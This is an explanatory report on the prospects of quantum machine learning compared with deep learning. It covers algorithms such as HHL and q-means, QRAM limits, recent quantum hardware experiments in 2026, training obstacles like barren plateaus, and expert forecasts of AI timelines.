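Attention, the part of a language model that compares tokens with one another, takes about *N*² steps for a text of *N* tokens. A quantum algorithm reduces this to roughly *N*^1.5 × √*k* if each token has a strong connection to at most *k* others. The saving again grows with the square root of *N*, so with today's slowdown the text would need at least 10²⁶ tokens for the quantum algorithm to be faster, compared with 4 million in the longest prompts in the SpikingBrain experiments.

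Clustering looks more promising. Developers group similar documents or images to find duplicates and choose the most useful training examples. With the usual method, k-means, the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of items. With a quantum version called q-means, it grows only with the logarithm of the number of items, provided the data fall into clear groups and the machine can look them up quickly. The break-even size of 5 × 10¹⁴ is only about 50 times the number of tokens in a large 2024 training set.

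Even so, it is close to Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of the effective stock of human text, and developers cluster whole documents, of which there are far fewer than tokens. The comparison also leaves out the number of clusters, *k*. K-means takes time proportional to *k*, while q-means takes time proportional to at least *k*². With 10,000 clusters, the break-even size rises by a factor of about 10,000.

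### HHL and its conditions

Many proposals for faster training rely on HHL, an algorithm that Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd published in 2009. It deals with systems of linear equations, *Ax* = *b*, where the matrix *A* and the list of numbers *b* are known and the list *x* is unknown.

The computer first stores *b* in the amplitudes of its qubits, so a million numbers need only 20 qubits. Any suitable matrix has directions, called eigenvectors, along which it only stretches or shrinks a list of numbers. HHL splits *b* into parts along the eigenvectors of *A*, divides each part by the amount *A* stretches it, and adds the parts back together. The resulting amplitudes are proportional to *x*.

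For *N* unknowns, a good conventional method takes about *N* × *s* × *κ* steps, and HHL takes about log *N* × *s* × *κ*, ignoring smaller factors. Here *s* is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row of *A*. The condition number, *κ*, is the largest stretch divided by the smallest, and a high value means that small errors in *b* can become large errors in *x*. The exponential saving survives only under strict conditions, most of which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson set out in 2015:

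- The computer can load *b* quickly.
- Each row of *A* has few nonzero entries.
- The condition number is small.
- The user needs only a summary of *x*, such as a weighted average.

Loading data and reading out results are the hardest to get around. *From Bits to Qubits* (Zhang, Rattew and colleagues, 2026) reviews the known methods and reports that loading *N* arbitrary numbers takes about *N* gates. With enough extra qubits, many of these gates can run at once, but the total number of gates stays the same. Each measurement of the output yields only a few bits, so recovering all *N* values takes at least about *N* runs. Either loading or reading out can lengthen a calculation from log *N* steps to *N*. Choi and colleagues give the example of finding a pattern in a DNA sequence. Loading the sequence takes longer than the quantum search, so the speed-up disappears unless the user runs many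 searches on the same data.

Neural networks fit these conditions badly. Their weight matrices are usually dense, with nearly every entry nonzero, and developers normally want all the trained weights rather than a summary of them.

Quantum computers might speed up training with Newton's method, which takes account of how the slope of the error changes and so needs fewer training steps than gradient descent. The method requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every weight. A network with a billion weights would need a matrix of 10¹⁸ entries, which is why developers don't train large networks this way. A quantum computer might invert the matrix faster, but loading the data and reading out the results would still take at least about one step per weight in each round. Nobody has shown that this approach would beat ordinary gradient descent.

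Zlokapa, Neven and Lloyd proposed another method, for extremely wide networks, whose training reduces to solving a set of linear equations. They found that MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, meets the conditions the method requires. Gundlach's group doubts that this result extends to machine learning in general. The method also gives the trained network's answer to a question without producing its weights, so nobody could copy the network onto an ordinary computer.

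### Quantum random access memory

Q-means and most uses of HHL assume that ordinary data can be looked up quickly. Quantum random access memory (QRAM) would take a combination of many addresses at once and return it with each address paired with its contents. *Quantum random access memory* (Giovannetti, Lloyd and Maccone, 2007) proposed a design called the bucket brigade, in which a request travels through a branching tree of switches. In a memory with a million cells, a request passes through only 20 switches to reach any one cell.

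A request for all the addresses at once must reach every cell. *QRAM* (Jaques and Rattew, 2023) distinguishes two ways of building such a memory. In an active design, outside electronics control every switch during each request. A memory with a trillion cells would need control hardware on a similar scale, and its owner could often use that hardware to solve the original problem directly. Jaques and Rattew prove that most of the theoretical advantage in linear algebra disappears when an active memory is compared with conventional processors running in parallel.

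In a passive design, the request would travel through the memory without intervention, as light passes through a set of lenses. This avoids the resources needed for control, but errors can't be corrected during the request, so every component must be almost free of noise. The memory must also exchange information with error-corrected logical qubits without corrupting them. Jaques and Rattew examined the existing proposals, found a serious flaw in each, and concluded that none is likely to lead to large-scale passive QRAM that uses few resources.

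The more often a calculation reads the memory, the less noise it can tolerate. Grover's algorithm reads it about √*N* times. At the algorithm's break-even size, the error rate per switch would have to be below 10⁻¹³, compared with 10⁻³ to 10⁻² for current gates. HHL reads the memory far less often and could tolerate much more noise.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that these problems might limit QRAM to around 2⁴⁰ items, or about a trillion. That is below the 5 × 10¹⁴ items at which even an exponentially better quantum algorithm breaks even with a conventional one that takes *N* steps. The quantum computer's slowdown relative to GPUs would have to shrink by a factor of more than 300 for the algorithm to break even within that limit. Better quantum hardware could achieve that, but only if it improved faster than GPUs.

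### Dequantization

Some supposed quantum speed-ups have disappeared because researchers found better conventional algorithms, a process called dequantization. The first well-known case concerned recommendation systems, which predict what a customer will like from incomplete records of what other customers liked. A quantum algorithm seemed to do this exponentially faster than any conventional one. Aaronson's *Customers who liked this quantum recommendation engine might also like its dequantization* describes how Ewin Tang found a conventional algorithm in 2018 that removed the exponential gap.

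Tang's method works because a few underlying tastes explain most customers' choices. Mathematicians call such data low-rank. The quantum algorithm stored the data so that a measurement would return large entries more often than small ones. Tang realized that an ordinary computer could use a similar data structure to pick entries with the same probabilities. When the data is low-rank, a small sample picked this way is enough to work out the answer.

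Reading an answer out of a quantum computer is easiest when the data contain a strong, simple pattern, but Tang shows that if a pattern is strong enough to read out, a conventional computer can often find it from a small sample. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Deep Learning*, warn that an apparent quantum advantage can vanish once the conventional algorithm gets comparable access to the data. However, the running time of dequantized algorithms can grow very steeply with the number of underlying patterns, so a quantum computer might still be faster in practice, although no longer exponentially.

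### How firm the forecast is

Gundlach and colleagues tested their forecast by changing its inputs one at a time, including multiplying the running times by factors from 0.001 to 10,000. In nearly every case, quantum computers still showed no advantage in matrix multiplication before 2050. Faster growth in the number of qubits made little difference, because time was usually the tighter limit. Gate speed mattered most for matrix multiplication. For Grover's algorithm, assumptions more favorable to the GPU considerably delayed the date of quantum advantage, while assumptions more favorable to the quantum computer hardly brought it forward.

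Mejia, Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing the Quantum Economic Advantage Online Calculator*, built a tool that lets users choose their own assumptions. They found that the forecast date for factoring large numbers is fairly stable, but the date for Grover's algorithm, which gives a square-root speed-up, changes a great deal with the hardware assumptions, so any single year forecast for such a speed-up deserves little confidence.

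The forecast extrapolates from superconducting machines, and other types could develop differently. Trapped-ion machines make fewer errors but are about a thousand times slower and a thousand times more expensive per gate. Neutral-atom machines rent for about a tenth of the price of superconducting ones, but there is little public data on their speed. Photonic machines, which compute with light, might be much faster. According to the paper, a fast photonic computer with working QRAM could change its conclusion about matrix multiplication.

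Quantum computers would also catch up sooner if GPUs stopped improving. Suppose the number of quantum operations a dollar buys doubled every year. Closing the 600-million-fold gap in matrix multiplication would then take 29 years, compared with nearly 70 if GPU performance per dollar kept growing 49% a year, as it has since 2023. Gundlach's group adds that neuromorphic or optical chips might take over from GPUs, so non-quantum hardware could keep getting faster even if GPUs stalled.

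The possibility of new algorithms is the hardest to assess. Researchers can't yet run large quantum programs, and they may discover better methods once they can experiment freely, as they did with neural networks. The model also leaves out quantum neural networks, because most have no known formula for how their training time grows.

Recent work on error correction improves some of the inputs to these calculations. *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (Tomašev, McClean and Bausch, 2026) describes renewed interest in codes that need fewer physical qubits per logical qubit. Neutral-atom machines can use these codes because their distant qubits can interact. For the surface code, Gundlach's group estimates that the number of logical operations per second rises as the ratio of physical to logical qubits falls, with an exponent of 1.5. Going from 4,000 physical qubits per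 logical qubit to 900 would therefore make a machine about nine times faster. That would cut the break-even size for Grover's algorithm by a factor of about 86, which is small compared with a gap of 600 million.

### A claimed advantage on ordinary data

The most direct challenge to the pessimistic view came in April 2026, when *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) proved that a small quantum computer can sort and summarize huge collections of ordinary data without QRAM. A conventional computer would need exponentially more memory to do the same. The proof doesn't depend on any unproven assumption about which problems are hard.

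Their method, quantum oracle sketching, reads one piece of data at a time, uses it to turn the quantum state slightly, and discards it. Suppose each of *N* items is labeled yes or no, and the computer receives *M* random examples. Each time it receives an item labeled yes, it rotates that item's amplitude by an angle of π*N*/*M*. Each item appears about *M*/*N* times, so the rotations for each yes item add up to about π, which flips the sign of its amplitude. The computer has then marked every yes item without storing the list, and a quantum algorithm can use the result as if it had looked up all the items at once.

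With this approach, an algorithm that consults a dataset of *N* items *Q* times with a total error of *ε* needs roughly *NQ*²/*ε* examples. For a million items, ten consultations and an error of 0.1, that is about a billion examples, which the computer must process while keeping its quantum state intact.

Zhao and colleagues illustrated the saving with film reviews and measurements of gene activity in single cells. They calculated that fewer than 60 logical qubits could match conventional methods that store 10,000 to a million times as many numbers. These results come from simulations on ordinary computers, and the conventional methods were general-purpose ones, not the best available for each dataset. Counting a logical qubit as equal to one stored number also favors the quantum computer, because at 4,000 physical qubits each, 60 logical qubits would require 240,000 physical ones.

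The advantage is in memory, which seldom limits a developer's ability to handle training data. Ten trillion tokens of text take up about 40 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. At 20,000 logical operations a second, a quantum computer would need 16 years to read them once, even at one operation per token. Zhao and colleagues accept that a conventional computer with enough memory may be faster in practice. Their result therefore avoids the need for QRAM but does not reduce the 10¹³-fold slowdown.

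It also covers simpler methods than deep learning, such as drawing a straight line between two categories. In the Quantum Frontiers post *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, the lead author writes that the results "do not yet imply immediate utility" for systems such as large language models. The post suggests particle physics as a better fit, since the Large Hadron Collider produces far more data than its operators can store.

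Markidis (2026), in *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, tried to adapt the method to current quantum computers. These generally can't accept new data in the middle of a calculation, so Markidis prepared the whole sequence of gates in advance on an ordinary computer, which gives up the guaranteed saving in memory. In a test on matching related DNA sequences, the method needed relatively few examples to work well, but the sequences of gates were still too long for existing quantum hardware.

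Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google's AI and quantum laboratories, expect quantum computers to contribute to AI first by generating training data. A quantum computer could calculate properties of molecules and materials that are otherwise hard to compute or measure. Neural networks running on conventional chips would then learn from the results.

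## Experimental results from quantum computers

The forecasts discussed so far depend on how quickly quantum computers improve. These machines improved quickly in 2026, especially at handling errors, but none of the year's three main hardware results involved machine learning. Researchers have tested quantum computers on learning tasks in separate experiments, with much weaker results on ordinary data.

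### IBM's sampling experiment

On July 30, 2026, IBM (2026) announced that it had worked with the University of Chicago on a calculation beyond the practical reach of conventional computers. In about 15 minutes, a superconducting machine ran a circuit with 70 logical qubits, 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates. Apart from the T gates, the circuit consisted of Clifford gates, which conventional computers can simulate easily, even with many qubits. Adding T gates, which rotate a qubit's state by an eighth of a turn, makes most simulation methods much slower.

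The task was to run a randomly chosen circuit and measure every qubit, which gives a string of zeros and ones. Some strings are more likely than others, and the computer has to produce them with the right probabilities. The strings have no practical use, but researchers chose the task as a benchmark because there are strong theoretical reasons to think that conventional computers can't do it efficiently.

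IBM's original claim lasted only a few weeks. In August, Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026), in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, simulated the circuit on Nvidia chips (Gu works at Nvidia). A direct simulation would have to track 2⁷⁰ (about 10²¹) amplitudes. But IBM had arranged the qubits in a line, and each interacted only with its neighbors. The simulation started at one end of the line and worked across the qubits instead of forward in time, so no table had to hold more than 2³⁵ (about 34 billion) numbers.

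Calculating the probabilities for all 2,051 of IBM's published strings took 37.3 minutes on 256 H100s. At the rental prices in the previous section, that would cost $320 to $640. Manabe and colleagues estimate that the same GPUs could have produced strings as accurate as IBM's in 10.6 minutes, compared with 16 minutes for the quantum computer.

IBM's group then joined the ends of the line to make a ring, so the simulation has no end to start from. The revised version of *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit with 64 qubits, 2,336 two-qubit gates and 314 T gates. The circuit produced 1,389 strings in 14.5 minutes. Manabe's group, now among the paper's co-authors, calculates that its method can't simulate this circuit in practice. A better method might still be able to, as one did for the circuit in the first version.

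The paper's more lasting contribution may be a way to check the answer. Martiel and colleagues first ran the circuit without T gates, so that an ordinary computer could calculate the correct result. They measured a fidelity of 0.38, where 1 means a perfect match with the intended quantum state. On this machine, T gates only change the timing of later pulses and add almost no noise. The group calculated that adding the T gates could lower the fidelity by about 0.01 at most, and concluded with 95% confidence that the full circuit reached a fidelity of at least 0.349. This argument requires weaker assumptions about the machine's noise than earlier sampling experiments did.

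### Detecting errors and correcting them

The machine only detected errors, although IBM announced the experiment as one of the largest known demonstrations of error correction. Twelve extra qubits checked the 64 used for the calculation while it ran, and the group discarded every run in which a check found an error. The checks caught 93% of single faults. They cut the effective error rate of a two-qubit gate from about 0.18% to 0.02% and raised the fidelity 131-fold.

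Correcting errors takes more redundancy than detecting them. With three copies of an ordinary bit, a majority vote can correct one wrong copy, but with only two, a disagreement shows just that something went wrong. A quantum code's protection depends on its distance, *d*. The code can detect up to *d* − 1 errors and correct up to (*d* − 1)/2. IBM's checks came close to a distance of 2, which is enough to detect one error but not to correct any.

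Only about one run in 2,600 passed every error-detection check, so collecting the 1,389 strings took around 3.6 million runs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the length of the calculation. At the same error rates, a circuit twice as long would pass about once in 7 million runs, and collecting the same number of strings would take at least 26 days instead of 14.5 minutes. Martiel and colleagues accept that error detection can't be scaled up indefinitely. The long calculations in the previous section, some lasting a month, would need a computer that repairs errors and keeps running.

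The number of logical qubits in an announcement is not very informative by itself. IBM used 76 physical qubits to protect 64 logical ones, while Quantinuum, which builds quantum computers from charged atoms, recently used 73 to protect one.

### Quantinuum's error-corrected qubit

In October 2026, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, reported storing a logical qubit on Quantinuum's 98-qubit computer, Helios. They put the qubit in a known state, ran 20 rounds of checks, and then used the results of the checks to correct the final reading. They repeated this with codes of three sizes:

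| Code distance | Physical qubits | Runs | Failed runs | Errors per million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 550 |
| 5 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 38 |
| 7 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 |

Each step up in code distance cut the error rate by a factor of about 12. Error correction needs this behavior because adding qubits also adds places for errors to occur. With less reliable hardware, a bigger code would raise the error rate.

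The paper's error rate of five per million is for each round of storing one qubit, which is easier than calculating with it, though Quantinuum's press release describes it as a rate per operation. It is based on only three failures, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from three to nine per million. For operations on two logical qubits, the rate was about 70 per million. These used the distance-5 code because Helios is too small to hold two qubits encoded in the larger code. That rate is still about a tenth of the rate for the machine's physical two-qubit gates, which Ransford (2025), in *Helios*, puts at 790 per million.

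The trend suggests that error correction may need fewer physical qubits than the 4,000 per logical qubit that Gundlach and colleagues assumed. If each increase in distance on Helios kept cutting errors twelvefold, 12 more increases would reach their target error rate with about 1,440 physical qubits per logical qubit. This extrapolates far beyond the three measured points, and kinds of error too rare to show up in 29,000 runs could stop the improvement much earlier.

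Codes can also hold more than one logical qubit. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (Potter, 2026) reports a code on Helios that stores two in a single block, with about 46 errors per million rounds for each qubit. Operations on the pair failed about 280 times per million.

A decoder, the program that uses the checks to work out which errors occurred, has to keep up with the machine during a long calculation. Lavasani's group decoded its results after the experiment, and its main decoder is generally too slow to use live. Deep learning is already helping to build quantum computers, since two of the faster alternatives were neural networks trained on simulated errors. They took a few hundred microseconds per round, about a tenth of the time Helios needs for a round of checks.

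Those timings also show that Helios is slow. Each round of checks takes several milliseconds, so the machine completes a few hundred a second. The previous section's calculations assumed 20,000 logical operations a second, based on superconducting hardware. Superconducting machines need much faster decoders, and Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) reports that one decoder has processed more than a million rounds a second on a single programmable chip.

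### Complete algorithms on encoded qubits

Perlin, He and colleagues (2026) combined qubit storage and individual gates to run two whole algorithms in *Fault-tolerant execution of error-corrected quantum algorithms*, a collaboration between JPMorganChase and Quantinuum. They encoded each logical qubit in seven physical qubits, using a code that can correct one error.

Their first algorithm, QAOA, looks for good solutions to problems with many possible combinations. It starts by giving every candidate solution the same amplitude. One operation changes each amplitude's phase according to how good the candidate is, and another mixes amplitudes between candidates. Repeating these operations with well-chosen settings makes measuring the qubits more likely to produce a good solution.

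The largest run used QAOA to choose which of 12 assets to include in an investment portfolio. It used 12 logical qubits to represent the assets, 97 physical qubits in total, and up to 2,132 physical two-qubit gates. The results were better than random guessing, but the longer circuit did worse than a shorter one with 1,132 gates because the extra gates added errors. An ordinary computer can check all 4,096 possible portfolios almost instantly. The group also chose a problem whose circuit happened to need few T gates.

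Researchers also used QAOA to find sequences of +1 and −1 that differ as much as possible from shifted copies of themselves. Such sequences are useful in communications, and finding the best one becomes impractical for conventional computers at around 100 entries. The sequences in the experiments had five to nine entries, which allow at most 512 possibilities.

The other algorithm was HHL, the method for solving linear equations described in the previous section. Perlin's group used it on four equations describing a quantity at four points on a ring, a system a person could solve by hand. The run needed 48 physical qubits and about 700 to 800 two-qubit gates. The best fidelity between the output and the expected quantum state was about 97%.

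None of these results has practical use yet, and Perlin and colleagues call the HHL problem a toy. They tested whether error correction helps a complete calculation. Two rounds of correction in the middle of the HHL circuit improved the answer, but further rounds could make it worse. For QAOA problems with up to eight logical qubits, the encoded circuits did about as well as the same circuits on unprotected qubits, but not better.

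Headline error rates can make a quantum computer seem closer to running useful algorithms than it is, partly because they may exclude T gates, which those algorithms need in large numbers. In one error-correcting code, a logical T gate failed about 2,700 times per million on an older Quantinuum machine. That is nearly 40 times the error rate of the logical operations in the Helios experiment, which were all Clifford gates, although the two experiments used different machines and codes.

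### Training a quantum neural network

Better hardware would help quantum neural networks, but training them has problems of its own. In these networks, the weights are the angles by which certain gates rotate the qubits. The network's output is the average of a measurement over many runs, and training adjusts the angles to reduce the error.

Since backpropagation would need intermediate values that measurement destroys, researchers usually work out the slope for each angle from outside the circuit. For the most common gates, the output *f* follows a sine wave as one angle, *θ*, changes and the others stay fixed. Two points on the wave are enough to calculate its slope exactly:

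slope = ½ × [*f*(*θ* + 90°) − *f*(*θ* − 90°)]

If *f*(*θ*) = cos *θ* and *θ* = 30°, the two outputs are −0.5 and 0.5. The slope is therefore −0.5, the same as ordinary calculus gives. This method is called the parameter-shift rule.

The two measurements give the slope for only one angle. As Ishikawa points out, a circuit with *N* parameters needs 2*N* evaluations per training step, while backpropagation finds every slope in one forward and one backward pass. By the operation counts given earlier, those two passes take about three times as much arithmetic as running the network once, however many weights it has.

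Each evaluation also takes many runs, because a single measurement gives only a random outcome. A thousand runs typically estimate an average to within about 3%. For a million parameters, one training step would take 2 billion runs. IBM's machine performed about 4,200 runs a second in the sampling experiment, so the step would take five and a half days at that speed. Large language models have billions of weights and train for many thousands of steps. Researchers can use fewer runs by estimating only some of the slopes at each step, but then each step makes less progress.

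### Barren plateaus

Making a quantum neural network bigger can also make its slopes too small to measure, a problem researchers call a barren plateau. Training usually starts from random angles, and many layers of random gates scramble the quantum state so thoroughly that the average output hardly depends on any one angle. Slopes this close to zero give the training program no usable direction for adjusting the angles.

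In the standard case of a deep, random circuit, a typical slope shrinks roughly in proportion to 2^(−*n*/2), where *n* is the number of qubits. Distinguishing a slope of size *g* from random variation takes about 1/*g*² runs, or 2ⁿ. Each slope would therefore need about a million runs with 20 qubits and about 10¹⁸ with 60, which would take almost 9 million years at IBM's speed. Correcting hardware errors doesn't help, because the plateau appears even in a perfect quantum computer.

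Some circuits avoid barren plateaus, for example by using few layers or a structure suited to the problem. However, Ji and colleagues point out that an ordinary computer can often simulate such circuits, which removes the reason for using a quantum one. They describe the trade-off between how much a circuit can represent, how easily it can be trained and how hard it is to simulate as a central unsolved problem. Nobody has proved that every useful circuit must fail on one of the three, so a better design may still exist.

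### Comparisons with ordinary machine learning

Many papers nevertheless report that quantum models beat ordinary ones. In *Better than classical?*, Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld (2024) looked at 55 quantum machine learning papers with the word "outperform" in the title or abstract. About 40% claimed that a quantum model had beaten an ordinary one, and only three reported that it had not.

They suspected that this was partly due to how researchers choose what to publish. To illustrate, they simulated 100 researchers who each try 20 quantum models, report the best one and compare it with a single ordinary model. The true average accuracy was 55% for the quantum models and 65% for the ordinary ones, but the published average for the quantum models was 74%.

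Bowles's group then ran its own comparison, testing 12 influential quantum models, chosen partly at random, on 160 small datasets. The datasets came from six kinds of task, all of which involved sorting examples into two categories. The quantum models belonged to three families: neural networks, kernel methods (which classify an example by its similarity to known ones) and convolutional networks (which look for local patterns in images). The group compared each family with a standard non-quantum method of the same kind and tuned the settings of both.

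The ordinary method ranked first in all three families. Nearly all the quantum models did particularly badly on what should have been the easiest task, in which a flat boundary separates the two categories. The quantum models also didn't catch up as the tasks became harder.

Another test removed entanglement from the models. Entanglement is the quantum correlation between qubits that makes large circuits hard to simulate. The models often did as well or better without it. The best quantum neural network, which places a quantum circuit between ordinary layers, lost no accuracy, so its accuracy may have come mostly from the ordinary layers. Two other models performed worse without entanglement.

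All three researchers worked at Xanadu, a company that builds quantum computers, so they had no commercial reason to want this result. Their circuits ran in simulation without hardware noise, which also favored the quantum models. The main limitation is the size of the circuits, which had at most 18 qubits. Quantum models might still have an advantage in circuits too large to simulate. Bowles and colleagues conclude that researchers don't yet understand which problems quantum models are good for.

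Small tests can also make quantum models look better than they are. Papers often use MNIST's handwritten digits but shrink the images to fit a few qubits. At 4 × 4 pixels, 70% of the test images also appear in the training data. Other papers test only whether the model can tell a 0 from a 1, which a very simple non-quantum method can do almost perfectly.

The strongest claim since then, a 2026 proof by Zhao and colleagues, is about memory. It does not show that a quantum computer learns from ordinary data faster or more accurately than a conventional one.

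### Learning from quantum data

The case for quantum machine learning is much stronger when the data are quantum states, such as those of electrons in a material. A conventional experiment measures each copy of a state separately and gives the results to an ordinary computer. Each measurement destroys most of the information in the copy. A quantum computer could instead store several copies and measure them together.

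Huang, Broughton and colleagues proved in *Quantum advantage in learning from experiments* (2022) that measuring two copies of a quantum state jointly can exponentially reduce the number of experiments needed to learn about it. One of their tasks was to predict the strength of any possible correlation among *n* qubits. Many of the correlations can't be measured together, so measuring one copy at a time takes a number of experiments that grows as 2ⁿ, which is about a million for 20 qubits. A joint measurement of two copies gives information about all the correlations at once, and the number of experiments grows only in proportion to *n*.

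A test on a Google processor with up to 40 qubits and 1,300 gates found a substantial quantum advantage despite the noise. Unlike most claims of quantum advantage, this one is based on a proof that counts the experiments needed rather than computing time, so a better algorithm on an ordinary computer can't overturn it.

Later experiments extended the approach. In 2025, Liu and colleagues used entangled light to learn how a physical process disturbed a set of light waves. In *Quantum learning advantage on a scalable photonic platform*, they report needing about 600 billion times fewer measurements than a method without entanglement. Google researchers combined a quantum processor with nuclear magnetic resonance, a standard way of studying molecules, to study the structure of two molecules with 15 and 28 atoms. The results agreed with conventional measurements.

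Quantum computers can also produce quantum data by simulating materials. On the same day as the sampling result, IBM (2026) announced that it and Qedma had simulated systems with up to 74 qubits, for which several leading conventional methods failed to give consistent answers. The simulation involved no learning, but Tomašev and colleagues propose training neural networks on such results.

These advantages apply to a narrow set of problems. In the 2022 experiment, the processor prepared the states it then learned about. Learning about a real material this way would require moving its quantum state into a quantum computer without destroying it, which is very difficult for most materials. The method also offers no benefit for text, photographs or existing laboratory records, which are already ordinary data.

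### How far hardware and learning have moved

Most of the recent hardware progress has come from encoding. Preskill put the error rate of the best two-qubit gates in 2018 at somewhat above 0.1%, and Helios, a 98-qubit machine, averages 0.08%. Achieving that rate across so many qubits is a real improvement, but a modest one for seven years. Encoding lowers the error rate of two-qubit operations by another factor of about ten. Quantinuum says the error rate for storage it reported in October is a tenth of the previous record.

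Progress on learning from ordinary data has been much slower. HHL dates from 2009, and in 2026 its error-corrected version solved four equations. Lower error rates will allow larger tests of quantum neural networks, but they don't reduce the 2*N* evaluations per training step or remove barren plateaus.

Zhao's method has a proven quantum advantage, but running it on a large dataset would take much better hardware. This estimate assumes 60 logical qubits and a billion examples, with one round of error correction per example. At five errors per million rounds per qubit, an error would occur about every 3,300 rounds. Six more steps in code distance, each cutting errors twelvefold, would lower the chance of an error in the whole calculation to about 10%. That would take around 32,000 physical qubits, more than 300 times as many as Helios has. At several milliseconds a round, the calculation would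 last a month or more, and its main advantage would be saving memory.

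## Expert panels, forecasts and company roadmaps

Governments and investors rely on expert judgement and company plans to estimate how quickly researchers will find better training methods or build better qubits, because calculations and experiments can't settle the question. These estimates depend heavily on who made them, when, and exactly how the question was worded.

### What researchers expect of deep learning

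The AI100 panel of November 2026 had 12 members and was chaired by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Evolved, Entered the Mainstream* (Winter, 2026) reports that an international committee leads the study and Stanford HAI administers it. Each panel answers the same 12 questions, so readers can compare its answers with those from five years earlier. According to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), the panel considers compute for the leading models too expensive and new data too scarce. The panel looks to better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning for further progress.

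The panel predicted where progress would come from, not that it would stop. According to Smith, its last conclusion was that if the current pace holds, the next five years should be as surprising as the last five. The panel admitted that few people in 2021 had foreseen the AI of 2026, and warned that its report "will be out of date by the time you read it". Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis ten days later. The panel's 12 main conclusions include no probabilities, so the next panel will find it hard to judge how accurate they were.

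An earlier survey looks more pessimistic. AAAI (2025), a scientific society for AI researchers, polled its community for a report that 24 invited researchers wrote between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Of the respondents, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.

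The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer, and slightly over 55%, or about 260 people, answered the questions on reasoning, so the 76% may also come from far fewer than 475 people. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, is narrower than the result, because the question covered all current approaches, not just language models.

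Someone can doubt that scaling alone will produce AGI and still expect rapid progress, because AGI is a very demanding standard and developers can change their methods as they add compute. The Decoder lists weaknesses that the AAAI panel saw in current systems, including poor long-term planning, an inability to keep learning after training, and no structured memory of past events. Developers might fix some of these with new methods that still use deep learning. The survey took place soon after the first reasoning models appeared, so some respondents may have counted reinforcement learning on reasoning as a current approach and others as something new.

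Of the respondents who took the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought that symbolic methods of the kind Marcus recommends would have to make up at least half of the techniques in an AI with human-level reasoning. Many of them had a professional stake in the answer, since 79% said reasoning was relevant to their own research. The Riemann proof only partly fits their view, because Lean, a symbolic system, checked every step, but a neural network found much of the argument.

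The AAAI and AI100 panels are not fully independent. Wooldridge also sat on the AAAI panel, and Peter Norvig, a member of the AI100 panel, contributed to AAAI's chapter on AGI.

### Dates for human-level AI

Other surveys have asked researchers for dates. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for digital technology, cites a 2023 survey of nearly 3,000 machine-learning researchers by the group AI Impacts. The researchers gave a 25% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by the early 2030s and a 50% chance by 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a newer poll, conducted in April and May, of AI experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events.

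| Year | Who answered | Milestone | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Machine-learning researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| 2023 | Machine-learning researchers | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 2116 |
| 2026 | Experts | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| 2026 | Superforecasters | Same as above | 2047 |

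The two milestones in the 2023 survey are nearly equivalent, because if machines did every task better and more cheaply than people, companies could automate every occupation. Yet the change of wording moved the forecast by 69 years. Forecasts also shift quickly over time. The same group's 2022 survey had put the first milestone at 2060, and a year of progress, which included the release of ChatGPT, brought that date forward by 13 years.

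The 2026 dates are conditional on the milestone arriving this century, and would be later if they allowed for the possibility that it doesn't. Reaching the milestone also means AI must beat strong professionals in every occupation, so one field where progress is slow could delay the date by decades, even if progress is very fast in most others.

Extrapolating METR's measurements gives a very different forecast. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow from 27 hours to 2,000 hours, about a working year, in 22 months. The forecasts differ partly because the methods cover different things, with METR testing mostly software tasks at 50% reliability, and partly because the poll closed before most of the autumn's results. Neither method is clearly better. Experts can account for obstacles that a trend line leaves out, but their forecast dates have moved a lot when new models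 surprised them.

None of these forecasts supports the idea that deep learning is about to stall. Most AAAI respondents doubted that scaling alone would be enough, but researchers in the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at everything within 24 years.

### Ishikawa's argument

Few authors have compared deep learning with both alternatives directly. Ishikawa did so in October 2025, in a review with a single author and no new experiments. The argument runs roughly as follows:

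1. Large networks need a cheap way to find the slope of the error for every weight. Ordinary networks have backpropagation, while quantum circuits and spiking networks have only costlier substitutes.
2. The main benefits that supporters claim for the alternatives, quantum speed and low energy use, are doubtful for most AI work.
3. Reasoning models let deep learning keep improving when text runs short.
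4. Specialized digital chips will make ordinary networks cheaper and more efficient.

Ishikawa concludes that quantum machine learning and spiking networks may find niche roles in hybrid systems but are unlikely to displace deep learning in the near term.

The first step is the best supported, as the earlier sections on training showed. Ishikawa adds that quantum gates are linear operations, unlike the layers of a neural network. Methods for preventing overfitting are also less developed for quantum models.

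On the second step, Ishikawa argues that quantum computing and machine learning are a poor match, because quantum algorithms do best on problems with an exact hidden structure, such as the repeating pattern behind factoring large numbers, while machine learning has to find approximate patterns in noisy samples. This is a good reason to expect few large speed-ups, but it doesn't rule them out. Six months later, Zhao and colleagues proved that a quantum computer could use exponentially less memory to learn from random samples of ordinary data. Ishikawa also leaves out learning from quantum states, where the case for quantum computers is strongest.

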